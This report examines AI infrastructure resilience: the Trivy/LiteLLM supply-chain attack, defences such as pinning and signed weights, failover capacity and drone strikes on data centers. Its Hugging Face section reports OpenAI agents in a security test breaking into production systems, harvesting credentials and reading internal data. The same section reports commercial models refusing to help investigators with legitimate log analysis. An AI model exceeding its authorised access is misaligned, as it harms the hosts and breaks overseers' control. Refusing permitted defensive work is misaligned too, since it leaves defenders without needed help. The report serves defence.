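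The attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), they exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub in late February and took a privileged access token. Aqua, which develops Trivy, replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. In *20 Days Later* (2026), BoostSecurity considers it highly likely that the attackers kept using the token stolen in February.

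On March 19 the attackers altered the component that runs Trivy in other projects' automated builds. Most projects request this component by a version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the source code. The attackers moved 76 of its 77 tags to malicious code, so projects using those tags received it the next time they ran a scan, even if they had changed nothing in their own settings. The malicious code stole the projects' secrets before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua stopped the attack about three hours later, but the attackers regained access and published more malicious copies of Trivy on March 22.

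LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its own software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame the attack on three weaknesses in their company's build system. The system did not fix the version of Trivy, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. Trivy, which only needed to read code, could therefore also read the token for publishing on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

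The attackers used the token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they bypassed the official build system and did not change the source code on GitHub, so a customer who read that code would not have found the attack. In the first version, the malicious code was in the gateway program. The second version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to other machines.

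The second version had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed a machine at FutureSearch, an AI company. FutureSearch reported the attack to PyPI. Hundreds of bots soon filled the public GitHub discussion of the problem with spam, and the owner's account closed it. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) inferred from this that the attackers very likely controlled that account too. Someone would probably have noticed the theft even without the bug, although Trend Micro (2026) argues that nobody would have. Aqua found the malicious Trivy code within hours, even though it ran without visible errors.

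Sources disagree on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. But Integrity360 (2026) puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. A marketing blog post by lilMONSTER (2026) says PyPI took much longer, 2 hours and 32 minutes, and reports more than 119,000 downloads. That total is at least plausible, since Hnyk's rate of about 1,000 a minute would give about 155,000 downloads over the same period. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

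Download counts don't measure the number of victims, since one automated build system can download a package many times and may hold no secrets worth stealing. The best-known victim is Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. SANS (2026), a security training organization, calls Mercor the first victim to publicly acknowledge harm from the campaign.

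The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The Record reported that Mercor did not immediately respond to questions about the claim. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The known harm was to confidentiality, and no AI service is known to have gone down or given altered answers because of the attack.

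Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) connects the attack to a campaign that started with Trivy, moved through two other groups of software tools and reached the communications company Telnyx three days after LiteLLM. The Trivy malware's code contains the name of a group, TeamPCP. Aqua says this label could be a false trail, but finds the attribution plausible because the methods match the group's earlier attacks.

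### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which a great many operators rely on for models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their entry into the production systems to July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's software processes datasets that users upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on the processing machine. The agents took control of that machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. In a test two years earlier, Wiz had entered Hugging Face's shared cluster in a similar way, using a model instead of a dataset.

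Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model, dataset or Space (a small application that a user hosts on the site), and it found its own container images and software packages clean. The agents did read some internal data and several of the company's credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later report in which the company says that the only customer content the agents read was five datasets. The datasets' names suggest that they contained challenges and solutions from security tests. The agents also read some records of search queries.

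Hugging Face reported that its own images and packages, which it can compare with known good copies, were "verified clean". For public models it reported only "no evidence of tampering". It can check whether a stored file has changed since its upload, but it can't always know whether the person who uploaded a change was the real owner. Neither finding rules out that the stolen credentials would have let the agents alter something. The agents seem to have wanted test solutions, but an intruder who wanted to plant a malicious model might have used the same access to do so.

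If someone changed a model on the site that hosts it, servers that had already loaded the weights would keep running the old ones. Operators whose servers fetch the newest version each time they start would be most at risk, and they also couldn't start new servers if the site went down. An operator that keeps its own copy avoids both problems, provided the copy was good when it was made.

Investigating the attack also exposed a dependence on commercial AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before they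 need it.

### How well the defences work

In *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, Schneier (2026) responded to the LiteLLM attack by listing "really boring things" that software projects have to do, including component lists, build records and signatures. These would not all have helped at the same point. Pinning is simpler and would have protected more of LiteLLM's users.

Pinning means naming the exact version of a component to use, so that a new release can't be installed unnoticed. LiteLLM's official container image pins its components, and customers who used it were not affected by the attack. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and about 88% of them had not pinned it in a way that would have avoided the malicious versions.

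A version number was enough in this case because PyPI doesn't let a publisher replace an existing file, but it was not enough for Trivy, because the attackers could move the tags. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions, and Aqua suspects that the attackers locked them after making the change. A safer pin uses a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the contents. If anyone changes a single bit, the hash no longer matches.

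Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious, and it keeps out security fixes until someone changes the pin. LiteLLM plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. Waiting one day would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM itself. But attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within days, so an operator needs a way to install urgent fixes sooner.

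**Signed weights.** A publisher can sign the hashes of a model's files with a secret key, and an operator can then check that nobody has altered the files since. Hashing one terabyte at 2 gigabytes per second per core takes one processor core about eight minutes, or 16 cores about half a minute, so time is hardly a reason to skip the check. The check would detect alterations made on the repository, a mirror site or the operator's own disks. It can't show that the model was sound when the publisher signed it, and it doesn't detect bits that flip in memory after loading.

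The thief may also steal the signing key. Aqua said the attackers tried to use their access to Trivy's automation to steal signing keys, but it had not confirmed that they succeeded. An impostor can also validly sign a file in their own name, so the operator has to know whose signature to expect.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, and Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its catalogue. These examples show that model signing has begun, but not that it is widely used. LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, but this protects only the customers who check the signatures.

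**Build records.** A build record is a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a file. SLSA, a public standard, defines levels of protection for these records. A record would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM packages, because the attackers uploaded them directly and couldn't have produced a record from the official build system. It would have helped much less against the malicious version of Trivy, because the attackers published it by triggering Trivy's own release automation. That version's record could have been genuine, so a user would have had to inspect the source code it named.

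PyPI counted such records on about 17% of uploads in 2025, so an installer that required one would reject most of PyPI. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishing, which gives a build system a credential that expires within minutes instead of a token that a thief can keep using. LiteLLM began moving to it after the attack, and so did Telnyx, according to Akamai (2026). An attacker inside the build could still misuse the credential before it expires.

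A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the software components in a program or container image. An operator can use it to check quickly whether a package such as LiteLLM is present, even if another package installed it, and which servers contain the video decoder behind vLLM's 2026 flaw. An SBOM doesn't detect attacks, and it would probably have missed the flaw that Oligo traced, because a list that names SGLang doesn't normally mention the file its developers copied from vLLM.

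Governments disagree about whether to require these lists. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to keep them. In January 2026 the US government withdrew a common set of security declarations for its software suppliers and let each agency decide what to ask for, including whether to ask for a component list.

**Measured startup.** A server can record what it loads as it starts. Each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it, and a security chip adds that hash to a running value:

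R_new = H(R_old followed by H(component))

where H is the hash function and R the value in the chip. Software can add to R but can't set it directly, so an altered component leaves a value that the operator doesn't expect. The operator can then refuse to send the server any weights or keys. Most operators who use measured startup check only the lowest layers, such as the firmware and the operating system, but they could also include the container image and the weights.

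The check compares software with an approved version, so it misses flaws in the approved version. A server with vLLM's messaging flaw would have passed, as would one whose operator had approved LiteLLM 1.82.8. The check also misses code that a program downloads after startup, unless the operator measures that too. The chip's report can't be trusted if someone has extracted the chip's secret key, which may be possible with physical access, as TEE.fail showed for Intel and AMD processors.

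Security chips that can do this are common in servers, but that doesn't show how many AI operators check the results. Apple has gone furthest in public. It publishes measurements of the software on the servers that run its larger AI models, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server whose software matches a published entry. This is much easier for Apple, which controls the phone, the server and the software, than for a company that rents machines from several clouds.

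## Backup capacity and moving a service elsewhere

When a server crashes, burns or fails its startup check, the operator has to serve its users from other machines. To make this switch, called failover, the operator must detect the failure, redirect traffic, have the model's weights ready at the new site, find free accelerators there, and restore users' conversations and data. Some of these steps take seconds, but finding accelerators and restoring data can take days, and some data may be permanently lost.

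### From the failure to the next answer

A load balancer typically sends each server a small test request every few seconds and stops using any server that doesn't reply. This quickly catches a dead server but can miss one that passes the test and then fails on real prompts. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, reviewed 156 serious incidents in a model-serving system at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Automatic alerts caught 74% of them before a customer complained. Most incidents produced general server errors, which they see as a sign that traffic kept going to programs that could no longer answer it.

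Within a site, the load balancer can redirect new requests in seconds. Moving users to another site often requires changing DNS records, and some devices keep using the old address for minutes or hours. A single address that covers many regions avoids this delay. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, offers one, according to *HACO* (2026), and customers can check afterwards which region handled a request.

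Engineers seldom rely on rerouting. It was the first effective remedy in only 7 of the 156 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, while 44 needed a change to code or settings. A quarter of the April incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of the May incidents took more than 49 hours. Most were partial failures, with 96% affecting a single endpoint, but these times are still long for a system with built-in failover.

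The weights are a smaller obstacle. Copying a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 minutes, and an operator can do it in advance. The new server then has to load the weights and prepare its software. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 weeks of failures in an Nvidia cluster of 918 GPUs that ran about 150 copies of various models. The copies restarted 5,762 times, or about 46 times a day, and the median restart took 3.5 minutes.

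One way to recover quickly from a crash is to keep a second, fully started serving program on the same GPUs, where it shares the weights with the first. In tests on a server with eight GPUs, the standby took over in less than 7 seconds, compared with 80 to 157 seconds for an ordinary restart under good conditions. The standby used 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory per GPU. The GPUs appear to have survived in at least 77% of the recorded restarts, so the method should help with most everyday crashes, though not when the building has lost power.

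### Finding free accelerators

An operator that loses its accelerators can switch to machines it holds in reserve within minutes, but renting more could take days or prove impossible, and buying them usually takes months. *SkyWalker* (2025) reports that companies serving models mostly use their own or long-reserved GPUs because they can't count on finding any at short notice. At Microsoft, the amount of spare GPU capacity limited how quickly engineers could move work off faulty machines. After a large failure, every customer of the lost site looks for replacements at the same time.

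Distance matters less than finding a free machine. *SageServe* (2025) gives a typical delay of about 50 milliseconds between US regions, and *SkyWalker* gives up to 200 milliseconds between regions in general. *WANSpec* (2026) measured response times between Amazon regions over three days. For users in three busy regions, the slowest 5% of requests had the shortest response times when sent to another continent, probably because the local GPUs had longer queues.

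### Restoring conversations and customer data

When an accelerator fails, the intermediate results of the conversations it was handling are lost. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, calls the cost of switching to a backup after such a loss prohibitive. *GhostServe* (2026) reports that these results can take up more than 300 gigabytes for very long inputs, so full copies may exhaust a server's main memory.

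Moving an ordinary chat to another server does not seem prohibitive, because the new server can recompute the results from the text. In *LUMEN*, Cao, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated the loss of a quarter of a model's copies in clusters of 4 to 64 copies. Users whose answers were interrupted waited an average of 24 to 29 seconds from their original request until the answer restarted. In the smallest cluster, they accounted for only 2.7% of requests during the disruption. The lost capacity affected most users more than the lost conversations did, because they had to share the remaining machines, and the average wait for a first token rose from 1.2 to 4.7 seconds.

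An operator needs to copy account records and stored files before a failure. A database can copy each change to a distant site before confirming it to the user. No confirmed changes are lost this way, but each one has to wait for the round trip. If the database instead copies changes shortly after confirming them, the most recent ones may be lost with the site. An operator that has only backups must load them before it can restore the service. At 10 gigabits per second, loading takes about 22 hours for 100 terabytes and nine days for a petabyte. Some customers of Amazon and Yandex had no copy elsewhere and lost their data permanently.

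Kevin Miller of the software company IFS told TechTarget that moving data out of a damaged region is harder in countries whose laws require it to stay within their borders. An operator in such a country needs a second site there, or permission to move the data before an emergency.

### Failures that strike both sites

Suppose that each of two zones has a probability p = 0.01 of failing in a given week. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both is p², or 0.0001. Now suppose that a fraction β of each zone's failures comes from a shared cause that disables both. The probability becomes

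P(both) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is one tenth, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent zones.

A third zone barely helps if the shared cause disables it too. If zones failed independently, a third would reduce the risk of losing all of them to 0.000001. But if one tenth of each zone's failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.1), it only reduces the risk from 0.00108 to 0.00100. With only two zones, halving β reduces the risk to about 0.0006. An operator with two zones may therefore gain more from giving them separate power grids and control planes than from adding a third zone with the same weaknesses.

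Official definitions of a cloud region can leave out the risk of losing more than one zone. The *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, part of the Pentagon's current cloud contract, defines a region as several zones set up so that work in one failed zone could move seamlessly to another. The definition does not cover the loss of two zones, which Amazon's customers in the Gulf experienced.

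A deliberate attacker makes losing both zones much more likely. Operators estimate β from past accidents, but an attacker who has disabled one zone may try the same method on the next. If the first attack succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and the second then succeeds 80% of the time, the probability of losing both zones is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, eighty times the figure for independent failures. An attacker can also wait until one zone is down for maintenance, or target a login system that both zones need. The second attack may also come after failover, when the remaining site is carrying all the traffic; Yandex lost its third site three days after losing its first.

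### How much capacity has to stay free

A backup site is useful only if it has room. Suppose a service runs on N equal sites and must survive the loss of any k of them. The remaining N − k sites have to carry all the traffic, so in normal times the service can use at most

(N − k) / N

of its total capacity.

| Number of sites | Usable share if one site may fail | Usable share if two sites may fail |
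|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | None |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

The expense of spare capacity may be tolerable for ordinary web servers, but accelerators cost far more. If a service needs 60,000 accelerators at its busiest hour and runs at three sites, its operator must own 90,000 to survive the loss of one site and 180,000 to survive the loss of two. At an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, the spare machines cost $1.2 billion in the first case and $4.8 billion in the second.

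Spreading the service over ten sites reduces the cost of spare capacity. With 75,000 accelerators in total, only 15,000 of them spare, the service could survive the loss of two sites. But ten sites need ten sets of guards, power connections and engineers, and each site holds a copy of the weights that someone could steal. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* quotes Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger of the University of Oxford, who makes a similar point about data. He says many small data centers are more resilient but harder to build, more costly to maintain and less effective, because operators have to keep the data up to date in all of them.

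The percentages in the table are upper limits, since delays grow before machines are full. When a service loses one of four sites, the load on each of the others rises by a third. A service that was using 70% of its capacity would then use 93%, and users would probably notice the delays.

Saereesitthipitak and colleagues ran two copies of a model with more traffic than one copy could handle, then stopped one of them. An ordinary restart took 148 seconds, and the median wait for a first token rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20. With a standby program, the stopped copy was back in 5.8 seconds, before the other one filled up. Fast recovery can therefore replace some of the spare accelerators needed for brief failures, but not those needed when a site is destroyed, because the site stays down far too long.

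Spare accelerators can train models or run delayed jobs until an emergency. By one estimate, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If a company with that share had three equal sites and could use every accelerator for serving, one surviving site could handle its average traffic. That site might not handle peak traffic, and some training clusters can't switch quickly to answering users. Still, a company that also trains models has a reserve that a serving-only company lacks, as long as it is willing to stop its research.

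### What each kind of backup survives

An operator can also choose a backup that works differently from the main service. Each choice protects against different failures, so buying more of one doesn't make up for lacking another.

| Backup | What it can survive | What can still stop it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare zone nearby | A fire or power failure in one zone | A regional blackout, war, a shared control plane | Spare accelerators |
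| Distant region of the same cloud | Most regional disasters | A worldwide software fault, stolen administrator rights, a closed account | Spare accelerators, copies of data, some delay |
| Second cloud | The failure of one provider | A flaw in the model, a shared supplier, a government order | A second contract, software for other chips |
| Smaller fallback model | The loss of most accelerators | The loss of every site, or of login | Worse answers, extra testing |
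| Model on the user's premises | The loss of the internet or of all clouds | A local fire or power cut | Machines that are often idle, staff to run them |
| Buried or hardened building | Many drones and blasts | Cut power or network cables, software faults | Construction, difficult cooling |

A smaller model lets an operator trade quality for capacity. If it needs a fraction c of the main model's computing for each answer, the N − k surviving sites can carry the traffic of N full sites when

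c ≤ (N − k) / N

If only one of three sites is left, the smaller fallback model can use at most a third as much computing per answer as the main model. The operator could then run all three sites at full capacity in normal times, without keeping accelerators idle. The smaller model's weights have to be at every site beforehand, and customers need to test the model. Weaker answers may be acceptable in a chatbot, but software that depends on the main model for difficult programming may stop working properly.

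A model on the user's own premises keeps working without an internet connection. It usually has to be an open-weight model, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't normally hand over the weights of their best models. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines to investigate the July break-in.

### How far apart is far enough

A May 2026 draft for the Pentagon's next cloud contract, the Unified Cloud Marketplace, calls for services that keep working "despite catastrophic failure of portions of the infrastructure", which could include an enemy physically destroying it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026). The draft also covers movable data centers and equipment that soldiers can carry, for places with poor connections. MeriTalk reports that bidding on the main part opened on September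 8 and that the contract could be worth $21.6 billion over ten years.

*Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) describes a further requirement that each provider have several data centers at least 400 miles (about 640 kilometres) apart and on separate power grids. The distance adds less than 7 milliseconds to a round trip through fibre, which hardly matters for AI. The requirement would have excluded some backups that looked sensible before 2026. No part of the UAE is 400 miles from Bahrain, and the three Yandex sites that drones hit in October were all within about 230 miles of one another.

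Separating two sites by 400 miles is good protection against storms and blackouts, but it is too little in a war with long-range drones. In October, drones hit a Sberbank site in Balakovo and a VK site near St. Petersburg within four days, although the two are about 1,400 kilometres apart. Distance also doesn't ensure that the second site has free accelerators, so a military customer that wants a model to keep running has to reserve those as well.

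### The UAE's plan to disperse and bury

The UAE is planning one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, a 5-gigawatt project led by G42, an AI company that the country's national security adviser controls. The original plan was a single campus in Abu Dhabi. The authorities began to revise it after the Iranian strikes, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, which cites six unnamed sources. Four of them said the project would now likely become a network of data centers across the country.

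Officials are also considering underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming, and will probably add blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, should continue at its original site with some changes. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location.

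None of this is official. G42 says work is going to plan and that it continually reviews the details. Reuters could not determine what the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

Spreading the project out would limit the damage from each strike. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, losing one would reduce capacity by a tenth. But air defences would have to cover ten places instead of one, and all of them would still be within reach of Iranian missiles. Spreading sites out within a small country therefore works best against an attacker with few weapons.

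Burying a data center mainly protects the chips. A buried one-gigawatt data center still needs a gigawatt of cooling equipment at the surface, as well as substations and cables. A strike on any of these could interrupt the service even if every accelerator survives. Protecting the accelerators is still valuable when new ones are so hard to get, provided the operator also keeps spare transformers.

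### Dispersal or local control

Herzinger argues that governments too often mistake control over a local data center for resilience, even though an enemy can plan an attack on a fixed building. Services can also fail without an attack, as when fires at South Korean data centers in 2022 and 2025 disrupted hundreds of government services. He recommends spreading data and computing over many places, being able to move work between them, and not depending on any one supplier. His main example is Ukraine, which moved data and important military software to clouds abroad, out of reach of Russian weapons.

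He is also Microsoft's defence and national security policy lead for Asia, and declares "a direct commercial interest" in governments using large clouds. His argument may still be right, but his examples favour his conclusion. He writes that providers in the Gulf limited the outages by moving work elsewhere, so the idea of depth "held under fire". Two months later, Amazon announced that some customers' data could not be recovered. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* likewise observes that the systems that kept running in the Gulf were the best distributed, not the most heavily fortified. This is good evidence for having copies elsewhere but weak evidence against hardening, because the article doesn't compare the damaged sites with any fortified data center that came under attack.

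The argument for local control is that a foreign provider can switch a service off, either because its own government requires it to or for its own reasons. Both happened to AI customers in 2025 and 2026, when Microsoft disabled services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry and a US order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide. A government that depended on either service could have lost access even if it had copies on four continents.

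Herzinger concedes that providers face political and legal pressure, and that governments can't take foreign partners' reliability for granted. The safeguards he proposes include contracts, using several clouds, and encryption that keeps the customer in control of its data. Encryption protects stored files well, but it can't make a provider keep its machines running. It is also less reliable for a served model, which has to process prompts in readable form. Hardware-protected computing can help shield those prompts, but TEE.fail showed that this protection has limits.

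His argument also works better for data than for AI. Keeping another copy of a database abroad takes cheap disks, but running a large model in a second place takes accelerators that few countries can get in quantity. Ukraine's example involves stored data and applications, so it doesn't show that a country could move a large AI service abroad during a war.

Both sides allow for a mixture. Herzinger accepts national infrastructure as part of a larger system, and The Strategist wants domestic capacity combined with allied networks. The domestic part could be small. If a government's essential work makes up 5% of its normal AI traffic, and a smaller model can do that work with a fifth of the computing, it needs local accelerators equal to 1% of what the full service uses. It would need that capacity at each of at least two sites, far enough apart that one strike or blackout doesn't disable both.

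## What attackers gain

Whether a backup defeats an attack depends on what the attacker wants. A ten-minute outage is useless to a government trying to slow a rival's AI research, but it may be all an army needs during a raid. Other attackers want to damage an enemy's economy, retaliate, send a warning or make money. Governments often have several of these aims at once and publicly give the one that sounds best, so it helps to compare their stated reasons with the targets they hit.

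### Stopping military use of AI

News organizations reported in March 2026 that the US military had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during its strikes on Iran. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) adds that the military runs Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work.

*Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, a second-hand account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Washington Post report that Claude was part of a system that helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Claude ran inside Maven, a targeting and logistics system from the US company Palantir, and human analysts checked the output when lives were at stake. In exercises, Maven reportedly let 20 people do work that had taken 2,000. If anything like that ratio holds in a real war, an enemy who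 disabled Maven for one day would gain a lot, because the small staff couldn't do the same work by hand.

An attacker with this aim has to interrupt the right work at the right time. The network links and login systems between commanders and the model are the most exposed layers because an attacker may be able to choose the minute they fail. The nearest precedents are attacks on communications and power, not AI. Russia disrupted the satellite company Viasat's modems as it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bateman (2022), in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, considers it plausible but unconfirmed that this weakened Ukrainian front-line communications. That October, Russian military hackers cut power at Ukrainian substations while missiles were hitting Ukrainian cities, according to Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026).

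The attacker also has to know where the model runs, and public reports don't show which data centers served Claude to the military. If those data centers were in the United States, the work would have continued whatever happened in Bahrain. An intruder in a military AI service may prefer to leave it running, because the prompts reveal what the military is planning. Bateman concluded that Russia's wartime cyber operations were probably meant mainly to collect intelligence, not to cause disruption.

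Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted Amazon's Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. A strike is a poor way to identify a site's role, and the claim also fits badly with Amazon's account that the drone struck near the site, not the site itself. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found no public information to establish whether the three Gulf sites were directly contributing to military operations. The lack of public information doesn't rule this out, since Amazon and the US military both have reasons not to disclose such work.

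UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* reports that Google and Microsoft more often lease space from local operators in the region. This probably helps explain why the drones hit only Amazon, because an attacker has fewer buildings to recognize as Google's or Microsoft's. Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, an explanation UNN takes from Bloomberg, can't account for the difference because Google shares that contract, as *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (Desmarais, 2026) points out.

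### Economic pain

Russia's Defence Ministry gives a military reason for its strikes on data centers in Kyiv. In Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), the retired colonel Rustem Klupov says the strikes have the wider aim of disrupting the infrastructure behind the state, the military and the economy. He also expects them to affect Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, also sees an attempt to damage Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. The economic aim is fairly well supported, since a retired Russian officer and a critic of Russia both describe it.

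Power and shared cloud systems suit this aim best, because one failure there reaches many businesses at once. A short outage rarely does enough damage. Many customers who can't pay in the morning pay in the afternoon, so businesses recover part of the loss. Lost data and weeks without servers are much harder to make up for. Physical attacks have usually been better than hacking at causing lasting damage. Bateman found that physical weapons seemed to have done many times more damage than hacking to almost every kind of target Russia attacked both ways in 2022. His evidence comes from the first year of one war, and hackers can also destroy data. In April 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service reportedly wiped 300 terabytes at a Russian data center, according to War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025).

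AI services seem to have accounted for little of the economic damage so far. Most of the reported losses in the Gulf and Russia were in banking, payments, deliveries and taxis. An attacker seeking to cause economic damage would currently hit a model mainly because it shares a building or a cloud with those services, though this could change as businesses use models for more of their work.

Russia attacked even though its data centers are more exposed to retaliation than Ukraine's. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centers are in or near Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones. Ukraine's are more spread out, and Samuel Bendett of the Center for Naval Analyses told The Kyiv Independent that Russia would have to keep hitting about a hundred sites to take down the country's internet. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit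 Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* explains that much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure also runs on Amazon's cloud and can move abroad. Trach thinks Russia accepted the risk of retaliation, while Bendett thinks it didn't expect Ukraine's response to go so far so fast.

Attackers have less reason to hold back if they depend little on their targets' suppliers. Iran and Russia make little use of American clouds, so they lost almost nothing when Amazon's Gulf regions failed. A government whose banks rented servers in those regions would have had to weigh the damage to itself.

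### Retaliation and signals

Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia* reports that Zelensky called the first Yandex strike a response in kind. An unnamed senior official told Politico much the same, according to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*. The timing and choice of target support their account, because Russia's concentrated attacks began two weeks earlier and Ukraine hit the same kind of target. A Russian pro-war blogger known as Art Jockey also blamed President Putin for crossing an informal red line. If that line existed, it covered only drones and missiles, since hackers had attacked data centers in both countries in early 2024.

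Politico also reported that Ukraine wanted to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. Zelensky later claimed that the strikes had also made it "easier to breathe" on social media by reducing Russian bot activity, according to CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres*. Because he said this after the strikes, it is weak evidence of why Ukraine carried them out. Cloudflare found that the bot traffic had merely moved to other hosts, according to Tom's Hardware.

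An attacker who wants to send a signal needs a well-known target and visible damage, so buildings are better targets than software. The length of the outage hardly matters. The Sberbank data center that was struck was unfinished and served nobody, and the bank said its services kept working. That same day, the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point wrote online, "You didn't think it would end with Yandex, did you?" The main restraint on such attacks is the prospect of further retaliation, which either side may misjudge.

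Iran's threats to technology companies also look mostly like retaliation. In March, the news agency Tasnim, which has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of about 30 sites belonging to companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ynetnews' *After Amazon data center strike, Iran threatens Google, Microsoft and Nvidia* reports that the list followed the bombing of a bank in Tehran. According to Desmarais, Tasnim listed most of the sites for developing AI or coordinating cloud services, and only four offices for allegedly serving "military entities". Many of the sites were offices, where an attack could kill staff without stopping any online service.

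On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 companies, including Boeing, Tesla and JP Morgan. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reports that the Guards accused US technology companies of helping to find people to assassinate, which is a military reason to attack them. But the Guards promised to hit one facility "for every assassination in Iran", so the number of attacks would depend on the number of assassinations, not on what each facility does. Amazon was not among the 18, although Vogt and Kollars (2026), writing for the Modern War Institute, include it.

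In July, the Guards gave both kinds of reason for an attack they claimed on Amazon in Bahrain. They called it a response to a US assault on Darkhoyin, a civilian site under construction in Iran, according to the telecoms news site Capacity. They also said they had destroyed an "intelligence data centre" that helped the US army, NDTV reports.

The United States and Israel had also hit at least two data centers in Tehran by early March, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). If those strikes came before Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centers, Iran could also claim to have responded in kind, but the order is unclear from published reports.

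### When a data center is a lawful target

The laws of war protect civilian objects. A dual-use data center, which runs civilian and military work on the same premises, loses that protection only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Kubo Mačák, an expert on these laws, told Politico that storing military intelligence or running military AI tools could qualify. Hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not be enough, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*.

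Retaliation doesn't make a civilian building a lawful target. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. To defend the Yandex strikes legally, Ukraine would have to show how the buildings served Russia's armed forces. Whether economic damage can justify a strike is more disputed. The United States also treats objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as lawful targets, but many other states and lawyers consider this too broad.

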